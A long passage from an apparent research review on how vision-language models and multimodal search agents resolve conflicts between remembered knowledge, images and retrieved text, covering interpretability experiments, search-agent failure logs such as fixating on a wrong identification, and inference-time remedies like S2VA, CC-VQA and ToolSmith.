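If the problem is that a picture lacks a written name, asking the model to write the name first might solve it. Paraselli and colleagues tried this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model had to name the subject, explain its reasoning in three or four sentences, and then answer. The prompt included two worked examples, one whose answer came from memory and one whose answer came from the passage.

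The table shows the percentage of parametric answers before and after this change. The starting figures are calculated from the changes the researchers report.

| Model | Named subject | Pictured subject |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11 → 15 | 36 → 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 → 15 | 32 → 31 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32 → 3 | 62 → 33 |

The gap between names and pictures stayed about the same in Qwen and Ministral. It narrowed in Gemma, but only because Gemma relied on memory more often for named subjects. The reasoning prompt made Ministral follow the passage much more often for both names and pictures.

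Yet reasoning in words does help models recall facts about pictures when there is no conflicting evidence. In tests by Venhoff and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 28% to 43% and also helped most of the other VLMs.

The order of processing may explain the difference. In most of these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Writing the name gives the model a new place to recall facts from, but it can't change what the MLP blocks have already added at the image's position. Later attention heads can still read the remembered answer from that position. None of the experiments tested this explanation, for example by hiding the image tokens once the model had written the name.

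### A model without the gap

Gemma-3-27B relied on memory almost equally with names and pictures, though slightly more with names for artists. Paraselli and colleagues repeated two of their interventions on this model. Switching off the MLP blocks had much less effect than in the smaller models. Blocking attention to the passage moved M toward memory with both names and pictures, so the passage had been suppressing the MLP blocks in both cases.

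The exception, Gemma-3-27B, supports the proposed mechanism, because the gap disappears in the model where the passage suppresses memory for pictures too. It also shows that giving a language model images doesn't have to create the gap. Size alone doesn't remove it, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had a 20-point gap when asked which country a building is in. The researchers don't identify what made Gemma-3-27B different.

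Closing the gap this way isn't clearly an improvement for users. Gemma-3-27B was consistent, but it accepted about 97% of the false countries whether the prompt gave a name or a picture.

### When the picture itself contradicts memory

Other experiments, which involve no retrieved passage, seem to show the reverse, with the picture overriding stored knowledge.

Ortu and colleagues studied LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using sentences that the models completed with common sense when they had no picture. When the researchers added a picture that contradicted common sense, such as the wolf howling at the sun, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the commonsense word in only 27% of cases.

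They then estimated which word each part of the network favoured by converting its output directly into scores for words. In LLaVA-NeXT, the attention blocks tended to favour what the picture showed and the MLP blocks tended to favour common sense, most strongly in the late layers. A few attention heads consistently favoured either the picture or common sense. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture directed about 60% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 28% for the 20 that most favoured common sense.

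When the researchers reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and increased the other group's attention to the text, LLaVA-NeXT's rate of commonsense answers rose from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%. The first change also raised Gemma-3-12B's rate to 83%, from a starting rate that the paper gives as 18% in one place and 24% in another. Making the same kind of change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

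Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image left both models just as accurate on a standard test of whether an object is present. These heads seem to matter mainly when the picture and common sense disagree.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the attention heads that let a model answer from memory when the picture contradicts it. They showed five models Golovanevsky and colleagues' pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked for either the colour shown or the object's usual colour. They kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. They then identified which heads could change the answer by copying the output of individual heads from one question's run into the other's.

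Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect, and most were in the second half of the network. Switching off the heads that promoted the right answer changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

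That conclusion partly depends on how the researchers found the heads. They kept the picture the same and changed only the question, so some heads may respond to a word like "usually" rather than to the conflict. When they kept the question the same and changed the picture, they found an overlapping set of heads. Switching those off changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. Answers from memory still seemed easier to disrupt than answers from sight, but in some models the difference was smaller.

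They also repeated the main experiment on a wider range of odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Switching off the heads changed between 38% and 59% of the answers based on memory, and between 4% and 14% of those based on the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

### Why both results can be true

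Gemma-3-12B appears in both sets of experiments. It usually followed the picture over common sense, but it relied on memory for 83% of the pictured buildings when a passage gave the wrong country.

The examples differ in what conflicts with the model's memory. The strawberry's colour is visible, so memory conflicts with the picture. The model can't see which country a building is in, so it uses the picture to identify the building and recalls the country from memory, which conflicts with the written passage. The footbridge example is closer to the building one, but there memory conflicts with the search results.

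The experiments also targeted different parts of the network. Paraselli and colleagues intervened at the subject's own tokens, mostly in the early and middle layers. Ortu and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues changed attention heads at the final token, where the model produces its answer, and the heads that mattered were mostly in later layers. The two accounts could describe successive stages, in which MLP blocks add remembered facts at the image's position and later heads determine whether the model uses them. To test this, researchers could give a model a false passage and switch off the memory-promoting heads while it answers a question about a pictured building.

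### Can the network register a conflict?

A model might follow the wrong source because it doesn't detect the disagreement, or because it detects it but resolves it badly. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of conflict in three open models that write out long reasoning. They gave the models problems in which the picture conflicted with the model's memory, the picture conflicted with the text, or the model's memory conflicted with the text.

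The built-in conflict appeared in the written reasoning for 78% to 90% of the problems, depending on the model. An AI system marked the passages containing the conflict, and Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict those marks from the model's internal numbers at each token.

A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, could identify the different kinds of conflict. For whole passages, its AUC was between 93% and 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers, around layers 15 to 22 in the two smaller models.

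The results for individual tokens were weaker. In one test, the probe missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflict passages and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. It missed 67.1% of the tokens where the picture conflicted with memory. Some of these misses could be due to words in the marked passages that have little to do with the conflict, but a monitor that checked single words would still miss much of the disagreement.

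A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The labels came from the model's own writing, so the probe may partly detect that the model is writing about a contradiction, rather than a hidden recognition of one. It could also pick up differences between the three sets of problems. For example, the probe identified every memory-against-text problem correctly in two of the models, but these problems may have been easy to tell apart because they didn't depend on an image.

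Still, the results fit those of Jia and colleagues, whose models could often detect a conflict when asked. These models seem to contain at least some information about a disagreement. Tang and colleagues could also use this information to influence the answers, though they could push a model more easily toward the source the benchmark treated as reliable than toward the other.

### From a false fact to the wrong bridge

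The proposed mechanism comes from fact conflicts, in which the passage names the right subject, but the captions in the footbridge case name a different bridge. Even if the network could easily connect pictures with names, the name "bridge B" wouldn't match what the model recognised as bridge A, so the captions might do even less to suppress remembered facts about A. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and none of the interventions tested an identity conflict.

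The order of the prompt also matters. Paraselli and colleagues put the passage before the picture, so the image tokens could use it. When a user uploads a photograph and the model then searches, the results come after the image. If the model's tokens can use only earlier ones, the captions can't affect the MLP blocks at the image's position. The model can weigh the captions against its memory only at the tokens that follow them. This could make it more likely to answer bridge A, or the outcome could depend on the late attention heads studied by Ortu and colleagues and by Lietzow and colleagues.

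The interventions were also tested only on open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and mostly on answers of a few words. Much larger commercial models may process conflicts differently, as Gemma-3-27B already does.

The most important case these experiments leave out is a wrong identification. The facts that escaped suppression were always about the right person, building or artwork. If a model mistakes bridge B for bridge A, its MLP blocks would presumably add facts about A in the same way, including the year A opened. The failure to suppress memory, which protected the models from false passages, would then lead the model to favour A's opening year over a retrieved passage that correctly gives B's.

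## How does an early identification shape the search that should test it?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the evidence and gave it to the model. A search agent has to find its own evidence, and an early identification can influence whether it searches at all, what it searches for and how it interprets the results.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a footbridge and asks when it opened. The photo shows bridge B, but the agent first guesses A. The agent could fail to test that guess in four ways. It could answer without searching. It could search for "bridge A" and take the resulting pages as confirmation. It could find a page that correctly names the bridge as B and dismiss it. Or it could overlook a detail in the question that doesn't fit A, such as the river the user mentioned.

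Most of the evidence on these failures comes from logs of agents searching the web. The logs include the case most controlled experiments leave out, where the model has the wrong name but the right one is available. But the researchers didn't control what the agents found, so it is harder to tell why a run failed.

### Answering without an image search

*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) contains 311 tasks built around video frames and figures from research papers. In a typical task, the model sees one moment of a sports match or an esports broadcast and has to find something that the image doesn't show, such as the date. The annotators chose pictures that a direct Google image search couldn't find.

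OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, answered 15.1% of the tasks without any search. It answered 19.3% when the researchers always supplied summaries of the top ten image-search results, and 36.0% when it could choose between text and image searches.

On the easier tasks, however, free choice lowered o3's accuracy to 54.3%, from 63.8% with the image results supplied. Tao and colleagues classed 94 tasks as easy because o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved them without search or with the image results alone.

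With the supplied image results, o3 solved 23 easy tasks that it failed when it could choose how to search. The researchers picked ten of these tasks at random and read the logs. In nine, o3 never ran an image search and relied on text searches or its own knowledge. In the tenth, it found the right sources but made a mistake in its final step.

The sample came only from tasks where image results had already helped, so nine out of ten isn't o3's overall rate of skipping image searches. The scores also imply that, when free to choose whether to search by image, o3 solved about 14 easy tasks it had failed with the image results, so the net loss was nine tasks. Some of the changes in both directions could be chance. Even so, in those nine runs o3 didn't use a tool that had already led to the right answer.

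Tao and colleagues suggest that o3 wrongly treated its understanding of the picture as sufficient. Their other counts could also be explained by agents' tendency to turn pictures into words. All the models ran more text searches than image searches. When a picture contained writing, o3 used only text searches in eight of ten sampled runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in seven of ten. After zooming in on part of a picture, o3 ran an image search next in only 18 of 627 cases, compared with 34 of 134 for Gemini. An agent with this tendency would skip the image search whether or not it was confident in its identification.

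A newer model also skips image searches but loses less accuracy by doing so. Wu, Gao and Yang (2026), in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, ran four models on 200 of the same tasks, with up to ten tool calls each. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified what was in the picture unaided and answered without a reverse image search. It got 39% of the tasks right, while the other three models got between 20% and 25%. Adding reverse image search to the available tools raised accuracy on the tasks the agents answered by 4.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 13.9 to 18.9 points for the others.

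Skipping the search can therefore be reasonable for a model that recognises pictures well, although it leaves nothing to catch the model's mistakes. It is unclear how often skipping the search is a mistake. The researchers used a language model to label runs that made too little use of the image. When a model from another family relabelled 100 runs, the two models agreed on this label only 25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.031, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed 98% of the time on whether the final answer was right, so the accuracy figures are much more reliable than the labels.

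Skipping the search is most harmful when the subject has lookalikes, as the footbridge does. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) includes 34 tasks that require telling similar objects apart. None of the 16 models tested solved any of them without tools, while the best search agents solved 15. The zeros are partly by design, because the researchers built the tasks so that memory wouldn't be enough, but they also show that a model's first impression of such an object can be nearly useless.

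### Searching for the guess by name

An agent that searches may still fail to test its guess. A search for "bridge A" returns pages about bridge A whichever bridge is in the photograph. If the agent has a 99% chance of finding such pages when the picture shows A, and the same chance when it shows B, the likelihood ratio is 1, so an agent that was 90% sure of A before the search should still be 90% sure after finding them.

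Yet the results can look like strong support. The pages exist, agree with one another, and give the year A opened. The agent can cite them for every statement in its answer except the crucial one, that A is the bridge in the picture. *Struct-Searcher* makes a similar argument about finding a building's construction year. Once an agent has the wrong building, everything it does next depends on that mistake (*Struct-Searcher*, 2026).

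The psychologist Peter Wason studied the human version of this problem in the 1960s. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them try other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries only 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" every time, although the rule is just that the numbers increase. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) applies this task to language models and locates the bias in which evidence the model selects, which can mislead the model even if it interprets every piece of evidence correctly.

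Searching for the guess by name can still be a good test if the agent compares the pictures it finds with the user's picture. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user's picture shows A rather than the similar-looking B. Photographs of A would seem to match the picture 95% of the time if it shows A, and 30% of the time if it shows B. A match would then raise the probability of A to 97%, while a mismatch would lower it to 39%.

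In one successful VisSearch-Bench run, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had to name an instrument with a silver frame and dark perforated plates. It first identified the instrument as a plate holder for a laboratory machine and searched for pictures of that product. The pictures showed blue aluminium, so the model reconsidered. A reverse image search then led it to the right answer, Pohl's grain cutter, which is used to cut grains of barley.

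In a failed run, GPT-5.5 had to identify a motorcycle, find its category on the manufacturer's website, and pick out models in that category with gold or red fork tubes. Its reverse image search returned an error. GPT-5.5 then searched for the Honda Rebel, a cruiser, and looked up prices and pictures of Honda's other cruisers. Most of those searches worked, but they could only return more cruisers, and the pictured motorcycle was in a different category.

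Search results can also agree with one another but concern the wrong person. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) describes an agent that saw a generic picture about songwriting, searched for Taylor Swift's induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame and answered with her name, when the right answer was Ben Peters. In an example from *ToolSmith* (2026), an agent searched for a donation without first identifying the person in the photograph, and credited Eric Schmidt with a gift by Reed Hastings. A tool that made the agent identify the person before searching corrected the error.

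### Finding the right page and dismissing it

In another failed run in VisSearch-Bench, Qwen3.5-397B kept its initial guess despite direct contrary evidence. The picture showed a photosynthometer, an instrument for measuring photosynthesis. The model mistook its parts for a separatory funnel and burettes, which are common chemistry glassware, and searched for those names. It then ran a reverse image search. The first two results were Smithsonian collection pictures labelled "Photosynthometer", and one was the same photograph as in the question.

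The agent described these as only similar equipment. It went back to searching for funnels, burettes and clamps, found shops selling them, and answered that the picture showed a titration and extraction kit. The shop pictures gave almost no support for that answer, since a search for glassware will find glassware whatever the photograph shows. An exact copy of the photograph with a museum's label is about the strongest evidence a search can return.

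GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake with a Leitz camera accessory that exists in a screw-mount and a bayonet-mount version. The agent found the original photograph in an article, with a caption that named the bayonet version, and opened that article twice. It still chose the screw version, with high confidence, because it thought the visible parts looked like a screw mount and several sales listings for similar items named that model. The agent did use retrieved evidence, but it favored weaker search results that fitted its own reading of the picture over the caption.

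Agents can also notice an error and later repeat it. Qwen3.6-35B had to name the makerspace, a shared workshop, in London's Somerset House. It first named one that belongs to a public library elsewhere. Partway through, it noted that this was wrong, and a later search returned the right name. But it used the first name again in its next summary and in its answer. The agent had recognised the building correctly, so the wrong name came from a search result.

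Wu and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate typical errors, from ten failed and seven successful runs that they describe in detail. The cases show that the failures happen, but not how often. Qwen3.5-397B corrected its guess about the grain cutter but kept its guess about the photosynthometer. It ran under different agent software in the two cases, but one run of each isn't enough to tell whether the software made a difference.

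The opposite error also occurs. When Wu, Gao and Yang gave their agents reverse image search, answers that matched the retrieved text but contradicted the picture became 8 to 14 percentage points more common in three of the four models. A language model again assigned this label, although the two judges agreed on it more often, 79% of the time. The extra image results made these agents more accurate overall but also gave them more wrong text to follow.

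### Treating unmet conditions as met

Questions often contain details that could expose a wrong guess. If the user says that the footbridge crosses a canal, but bridge A actually crosses a river, the agent should drop A, which it can do only if it checks what A crosses.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, studied agents that often don't test their early answers. Their benchmark has 300 text-only questions, written and checked by Korean speakers, each with at least four steps or conditions. In failed runs, they found a pattern they call candidate capture, in which the agent commits to a plausible answer before checking every condition, then searches only for material about that answer and treats the remaining conditions as satisfied.

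In one example, the agent had to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. It started from the clues about the song instead, settled on the wrong drama, *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, and returned a song that is on that drama's soundtrack.

The researchers identified the pattern by hand and don't say how often it occurs. They do show that the models searched often in failed runs. GPT-5.5, the best model, answered 45.7% of the questions correctly. With a limit of ten searches, it averaged 9.2 when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. The extra searches didn't necessarily cause the errors, since harder questions probably need more of them. But doubling the limit to 20 helped little when two other models were tested on 100 questions. Accuracy went from 29% to 28% for one and from 12% to 16% for the other.

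Two of the VisSearch-Bench failures contain a clearer warning sign. In one, GPT-5.5 had to locate a piece of an old map and name the national monument there. It found a page about Mondovi, Washington, that mentioned the same canyon name and a gravel pit, and accepted the match without seeing the map. It then couldn't find a national monument in the area. In the other, the motorcycle case, it found that none of Honda's cruisers had the right fork tubes.

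Both results were good reasons to doubt the identification, because the questions implied that a monument and suitable motorcycles existed. The agent instead treated the results as findings, reporting that it couldn't determine the monument and that no motorcycle qualified.

### How often a wrong guess is to blame

Tao and colleagues provide the best available estimate for questions about pictures. They read the roughly 237 wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave when it could search freely and assigned each a single main cause. They attributed 11.5% (about 27) to the model fixing on a wrong event from memory, then either not searching or discounting pages that contradicted it. In 51.1% (about 121), the model found no relevant information.

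A wrong guess from memory therefore causes some failures, but it is far from the most common cause. The 11.5% figure could be too low, however, because Tao and colleagues say that the agents often found nothing when their queries were noisy or too specific, and a query that contains the wrong name is likely to miss the right page. Each error has only one label, so such a case would count only as a failed search. The figure also combines agents that never searched with agents that rejected what they found, two problems that need different remedies.

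In *MERRIN*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked at where an agent first goes wrong in a chain of steps. Their questions don't come with a picture, and answering them requires finding an image, video or recording on the web. For 50 two-step questions, annotators wrote down the correct intermediate answers and compared them with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the wrong answers, 57.7% failed at the first step and 42.3% at the second. With only 50 questions, those percentages must correspond to 15 and 11 of 26 wrong answers, a difference of four. First-step errors also include picking a misleading source, so they aren't all wrong guesses that the agent failed to test.

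Searching too much can be as harmful as searching too little. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent ran out of time before answering 33.1% of the MERRIN questions, after searching and reading for up to 15 minutes. Students correctly answered 71.4% of a sample of 50 questions, averaging 2.9 searches per question. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 9.1 searches and got 40.1% right. Developers who train agents to check their guesses more often will have to avoid making excessive searching worse.

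### Planting a wrong guess

Logs don't record what an agent would have done without its guess. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this directly, though only with text. They created collections of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and things, so that the models could not answer from memory. Each agent could make up to eight tool calls to search and open the documents. The user suggested a wrong answer at the start of some runs and made no suggestion in others.

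The table gives the effect of the wrong suggestion in percentage points. The last column is the drop in the share of runs that retrieved at least one document supporting the right answer.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fall in runs that retrieved contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
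| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The same wrong guess can harm different models at different stages. The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the contrary evidence, as the argument about self-confirming queries predicts. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku retrieved it as often as before but still did worse, so they must have either left it unopened or opened it and answered wrongly anyway. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable harm.

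This also makes it hard to find one instruction that helps every model. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for contrary evidence or read both sides, some opened more contrary evidence and became less accurate, while others opened hardly any more and became more accurate.

The order of the search results also mattered. Nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points, when the first page of results listed the document for that answer above the one for the right answer rather than below it. When the researchers supplied all the evidence at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one model. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that experiments with documents supplied up front may underestimate how much a search agent depends on what it sees first. In the footbridge example, that first result could be whichever lookalike the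 search engine ranks highest.

This experiment's main limitation is that the wrong guess came from the user. A model may favor a guess because the user suggested it, which wouldn't apply to the model's own recognition of a picture. When the models produced the first hypothesis themselves, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

### What outsiders can infer about the cause

Chatbot users usually see even less than the researchers who read these logs. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images. It reported in August 2026 that multiple models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published articles on those claims.

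The answers given after publication are more interesting because a correction was on the web by then. A wrong answer alone doesn't show why the chatbot failed to use it. The chatbot could have missed the correction by not searching, or by searching in words that brought up the false claim. It could also have found the correction and dismissed it, or found it alongside many pages repeating the claim and followed the majority. In that last case, it would have relied too much on retrieved evidence rather than on its own guess.

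A full log rules out some explanations of an agent's behaviour. It shows whether the agent ran an image search, what search terms it used and which pages it opened, but not why. An agent may skip an image search because it is confident, because it usually prefers text searches, or because it has few tool calls left. Labels for such behaviour often include an interpretation. For example, *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as showing confirmation bias if more than half of its tool calls pursue one wrong answer. An agent that was just as fixed on a right answer wouldn't count, although it might have searched in the same way.

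Rerunning a failed task with one thing changed would give better evidence of what caused the failure. For the photosynthometer, researchers could give the same model the same search results without its earlier remarks about funnels and burettes. If it then accepted the museum's label, its early guess probably caused the error. If it still identified the picture as a chemistry kit, the fault would lie in how it reads pictures or weighs sources.

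## Can reliance on evidence be corrected without retraining the model?

The agent that misidentified the photosynthometer wrote about funnels and burettes before it found the museum's label. Developers who can't retrain such a model can still control what it reads first, what it compares and how it starts a search. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also change the values it computes as it runs.

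Simpler measures help only partly. Telling a model to distrust a detector undid less than half the effect of the detector's false report, and asking for written reasoning left most of the gap between names and pictures. Comparing answers with and without the documents can reveal a disagreement but doesn't show which answer is right.

### Describing the picture before reading the text

Lai and Huang propose System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA), which calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model acts as a witness. It receives the picture and the question but not the outside text, and writes a report of what the picture shows, with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the second call, the model acts as an arbiter and gives the final answer from the question, the text and the report, without receiving the picture.

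Under its prompt, the arbiter should trust the report if the report's confidence is above 0.7 and it contradicts the text. The arbiter may rely on the text if the report's confidence is below 0.4 or the witness couldn't see what the question asks about. Otherwise, it should weigh the two, with a preference for the report. No code enforces these thresholds.

The main test used 499 pictures of odd scenes, each with a false sentence describing a more ordinary scene. In one, the picture showed salt as the sweetener for coffee, and the sentence described sugar instead. GPT-5.1 answered "sugar" when it received the picture and sentence together, and "salt" with S2VA. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. The middle column is for a two-call version in which the witness also reads the text.

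| Model | One call | Two calls, text in both | S2VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

For most models, more of the gain comes from making two calls than from hiding the text. Hiding the text added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 to 8.2 points for four others, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by about 5 points. GPT-5.1 got some of the gain in a single call, reaching 73.5% when the prompt made it list the evidence from the picture and the text separately.

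The benefit also depends on which model writes the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences for the main test. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the pictures, S2VA still raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 68% to 85%, but it lowered the accuracy of the other three models tested by 4 to 16 points.

The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the gain. For the question "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?", the benchmark counts "fork" as correct because the picture shows a fork, although "spoon" answers the question as written. The arbiter's prompt instructs the model to answer about this particular picture rather than about what is typical, so some of the improvement may come from clarifying the question. This would also help explain why five of the six models did worse under S2VA when the outside sentence was true than when it was false. A true sentence doesn't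 contradict the report, so it doesn't trigger the instruction to trust the report.

S2VA takes about 1.5 times as long as a single call.

### When the first call is confidently wrong

Suppose the witness receives the footbridge photograph and the question "Which bridge is this?" It reports bridge A with a confidence of 0.9. The arbiter then reads the report along with captions naming bridge B. Because the report contradicts the captions and its confidence is above 0.7, the arbiter answers A.

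S2VA's steps lead to the same answer whether the photograph shows A or B, so they protect a right answer if it shows A but produce a wrong one if it shows B. The arbiter can't detect the mistake by comparing the photograph with the pictures from the search, because it doesn't have the photograph.

The rule also doesn't account for the strength of the contrary evidence. If the witness is 75% sure of A and this confidence is accurate, three independent captions, each with a likelihood ratio of three against A, would leave A only 10% likely, but the arbiter's instructions would still favour A.

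The thresholds also seem unlikely to catch many bad reports. Lai and Huang simulated a system that used Claude Sonnet 4.5's S2VA answer only when the witness's confidence reached a chosen level, and otherwise used its one-call answer. Raising that level from 0 to 0.85 hardly changed accuracy, because most confidence scores were above 0.85. If the witness were as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was in WorldVQA, the arbiter would nearly always keep the first name.

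S2VA therefore makes a model more likely to keep its identification of an image, whether that identification is right or wrong. The main test measures only how well the model keeps right identifications, because the outside text is false and the image determines the right answer. Lai and Huang warn against using this preference for the image as a general rule.

A witness that described the bridge instead of naming it "bridge A" might do less harm, because the arbiter could check details such as "three arches, with a date on the parapet" against a page about bridge B, rather than having only the witness's conclusion. But a description can also lose information. For example, Qwen3-VL-Instruct correctly recognised a cricket in one call, then answered "grasshopper or katydid" under S2VA.

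### Comparing memory with the documents

Another approach, which needs no training, is to treat the model's own knowledge as one more source to compare with the retrieved pages. *CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first has the model write an answer and some background knowledge from memory, in a form similar to a retrieved article. For its own text and each retrieved section, the model then states which visible features are relevant to the conclusion. Finally, it summarises where the sources disagree and which visual details could resolve the disagreement. For example, if two sources identify a mushroom differently because they describe different stems, the summary identifies the stem as the detail to check.

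Retrieved sections contain a lot of irrelevant text, averaging 107 sentences each in one sample. CC-VQA therefore gives every sentence a relevance score:

relevance = ½ × (similarity to the question + similarity to the picture)

After the VLM rewrites the question to describe the pictured subject, a separate model, EVA-CLIP, measures both similarities. Position numbers normally increase by one per token. In the least relevant sentences, CC-VQA increases them by only 0.5, which is meant to reduce the attention those sentences receive. It also adjusts the probabilities of the words in the final answer based on how much memory and the documents disagree, how uncertain each is, and how relevant the sentences are.

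CoRe-MMRAG, by Tian and colleagues, has four steps. The model answers from memory, chooses the most relevant of five retrieved entries, answers again from that entry, and then compares the two answers to produce a final one. It judges each entry's picture and article together because the most similar picture and the most relevant article may belong to different entries. But the retrieved entries are already in the input at the first step, with only an instruction to ignore them, so they could influence the answer that is supposed to come from memory. CC-VQA avoids this by asking for the model's own knowledge before adding the documents.

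Both methods have results on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic VQA, two benchmarks whose questions about pictured subjects usually require encyclopedia knowledge. The table gives percentage accuracy with ordinary retrieval, then with each method. The Encyclopedic VQA figures are for questions that need only one fact.

| Method | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic VQA |
|---|---|---|
| CC-VQA | 41.8 → 45.1 | 36.7 → 41.4 |
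| CoRe-MMRAG, prompts only | 40.9 → 42.9 | 17.9 → 20.1 |
| CoRe-MMRAG, after fine-tuning | 43.0 → 46.5 | 24.3 → 27.2 |

The two methods use different base models and retrieval set-ups, so the gains are easier to compare than the final scores. The baseline in the last row was also fine-tuned. Tian and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples from each benchmark, which took about ten hours on eight H100 GPUs. One training objective used questions that the model got right only from memory or only with retrieval, and rewarded it for answering correctly. The paper's abstract reports gains of 5.6 and 9.3 points for this trained version over an untrained baseline. The prompts alone added about 2 points on each benchmark.

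On 10,000 InfoSeek questions, Hong and colleagues also found that ordinary retrieval turned a wrong answer right in 16.8% of cases and a right answer wrong in 10.5%. With CC-VQA, these figures were 18.6% and 7.7%. The method therefore seems to increase corrections and reduce new errors, in a test where the bad evidence came from real retrieval mistakes rather than planted falsehoods. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the figures imply that ordinary retrieval improved accuracy by about 6 points, whereas the improvement in the main results is 18 points.

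The corrected answers also don't show how often the method fixed a wrong name, because a model that correctly recognises a bridge but doesn't know when it opened will likewise go from wrong to right when it retrieves the date.

Much of CC-VQA's gain may come from reading good pages better. When the researchers made sure the documents included the right section, its lead over ordinary retrieval grew to 11 points. When they added the method's parts one at a time, comparing the visual evidence contributed 1.9 of the 3.6 points gained, and the sentence scores contributed the other 1.7.

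CoRe-MMRAG hardly helped when the right entry was missing from the search results. This happened for about a third of the InfoSeek questions, where none of the five retrieved entries was the right one. On those questions, the untrained version got 16.7% right, compared with 16.6% for ordinary retrieval and 16.4% for memory alone. The method would probably make little difference in the footbridge case, where the search may return only lookalikes.

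CC-VQA could also have trouble with lookalikes, because relevant evidence isn't necessarily true. A sentence about bridge B's stone arches would score well if the user's photograph showed similar arches. The comparison would help only if the documents mentioned a visible difference between A and B and the model could see it.

Both methods need more computation than generating a single answer. With three retrieved sections, CC-VQA calls the model about eight times, while ordinary retrieval calls it once to write the answer.

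### Identifying the subject before looking up a fact

These methods work with documents that a search has already found. The ToolSmith framework changes the search by giving an agent new tools that combine several steps. Many of these tools identify the subject of a picture before looking it up.

*ToolSmith* builds its tools from questions that an agent got wrong. A language model identifies which failures a new tool could have prevented, and the framework groups similar failures. GPT-5 then writes a Python tool for each group that the existing tools don't cover. The framework test-runs the code, has a language model review it, and discards near-duplicates. This produced 264 tools. For each new question, the agent receives the ten most relevant of these, plus eight basic tools.

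In one example, the agent had to name the event a pictured woman was associated with. With the basic tools, it guessed from the picture that the event was a Mississippi beauty pageant and searched for that. When a generated tool first identified her as Beatrice Luigi Gomez, the agent found the right event, Miss Universe Philippines 2021.

The basic tools already included reverse image search, so part of the new tools' effect was to change when the agents used it. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after adding the new tools. The first column covers the three benchmarks that supplied the failed questions, but uses different questions from them. The second covers ten other benchmarks.

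| Agent's model | Three familiar benchmarks | Ten new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.9 → 50.1 | 26.6 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.5 → 57.1 | 31.3 → 34.3 |
| GPT-5 | 51.8 → 52.8 | 39.8 → 42.2 |

These gains can't all be credited to identifying the subject first, because some of the tools look up one particular kind of fact and others rank sources by the website's authority. A fairer test would give agents only the basic tools and require an image search before any text search.

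Generating the tools with GPT-5 cost about $41 and took just under three hours. Each question then needs about 2,000 extra tokens to describe the tools. A weak generator can write tools that lead to lower accuracy than the basic tools, as Qwen3-VL-8B did on both benchmarks used for that comparison.

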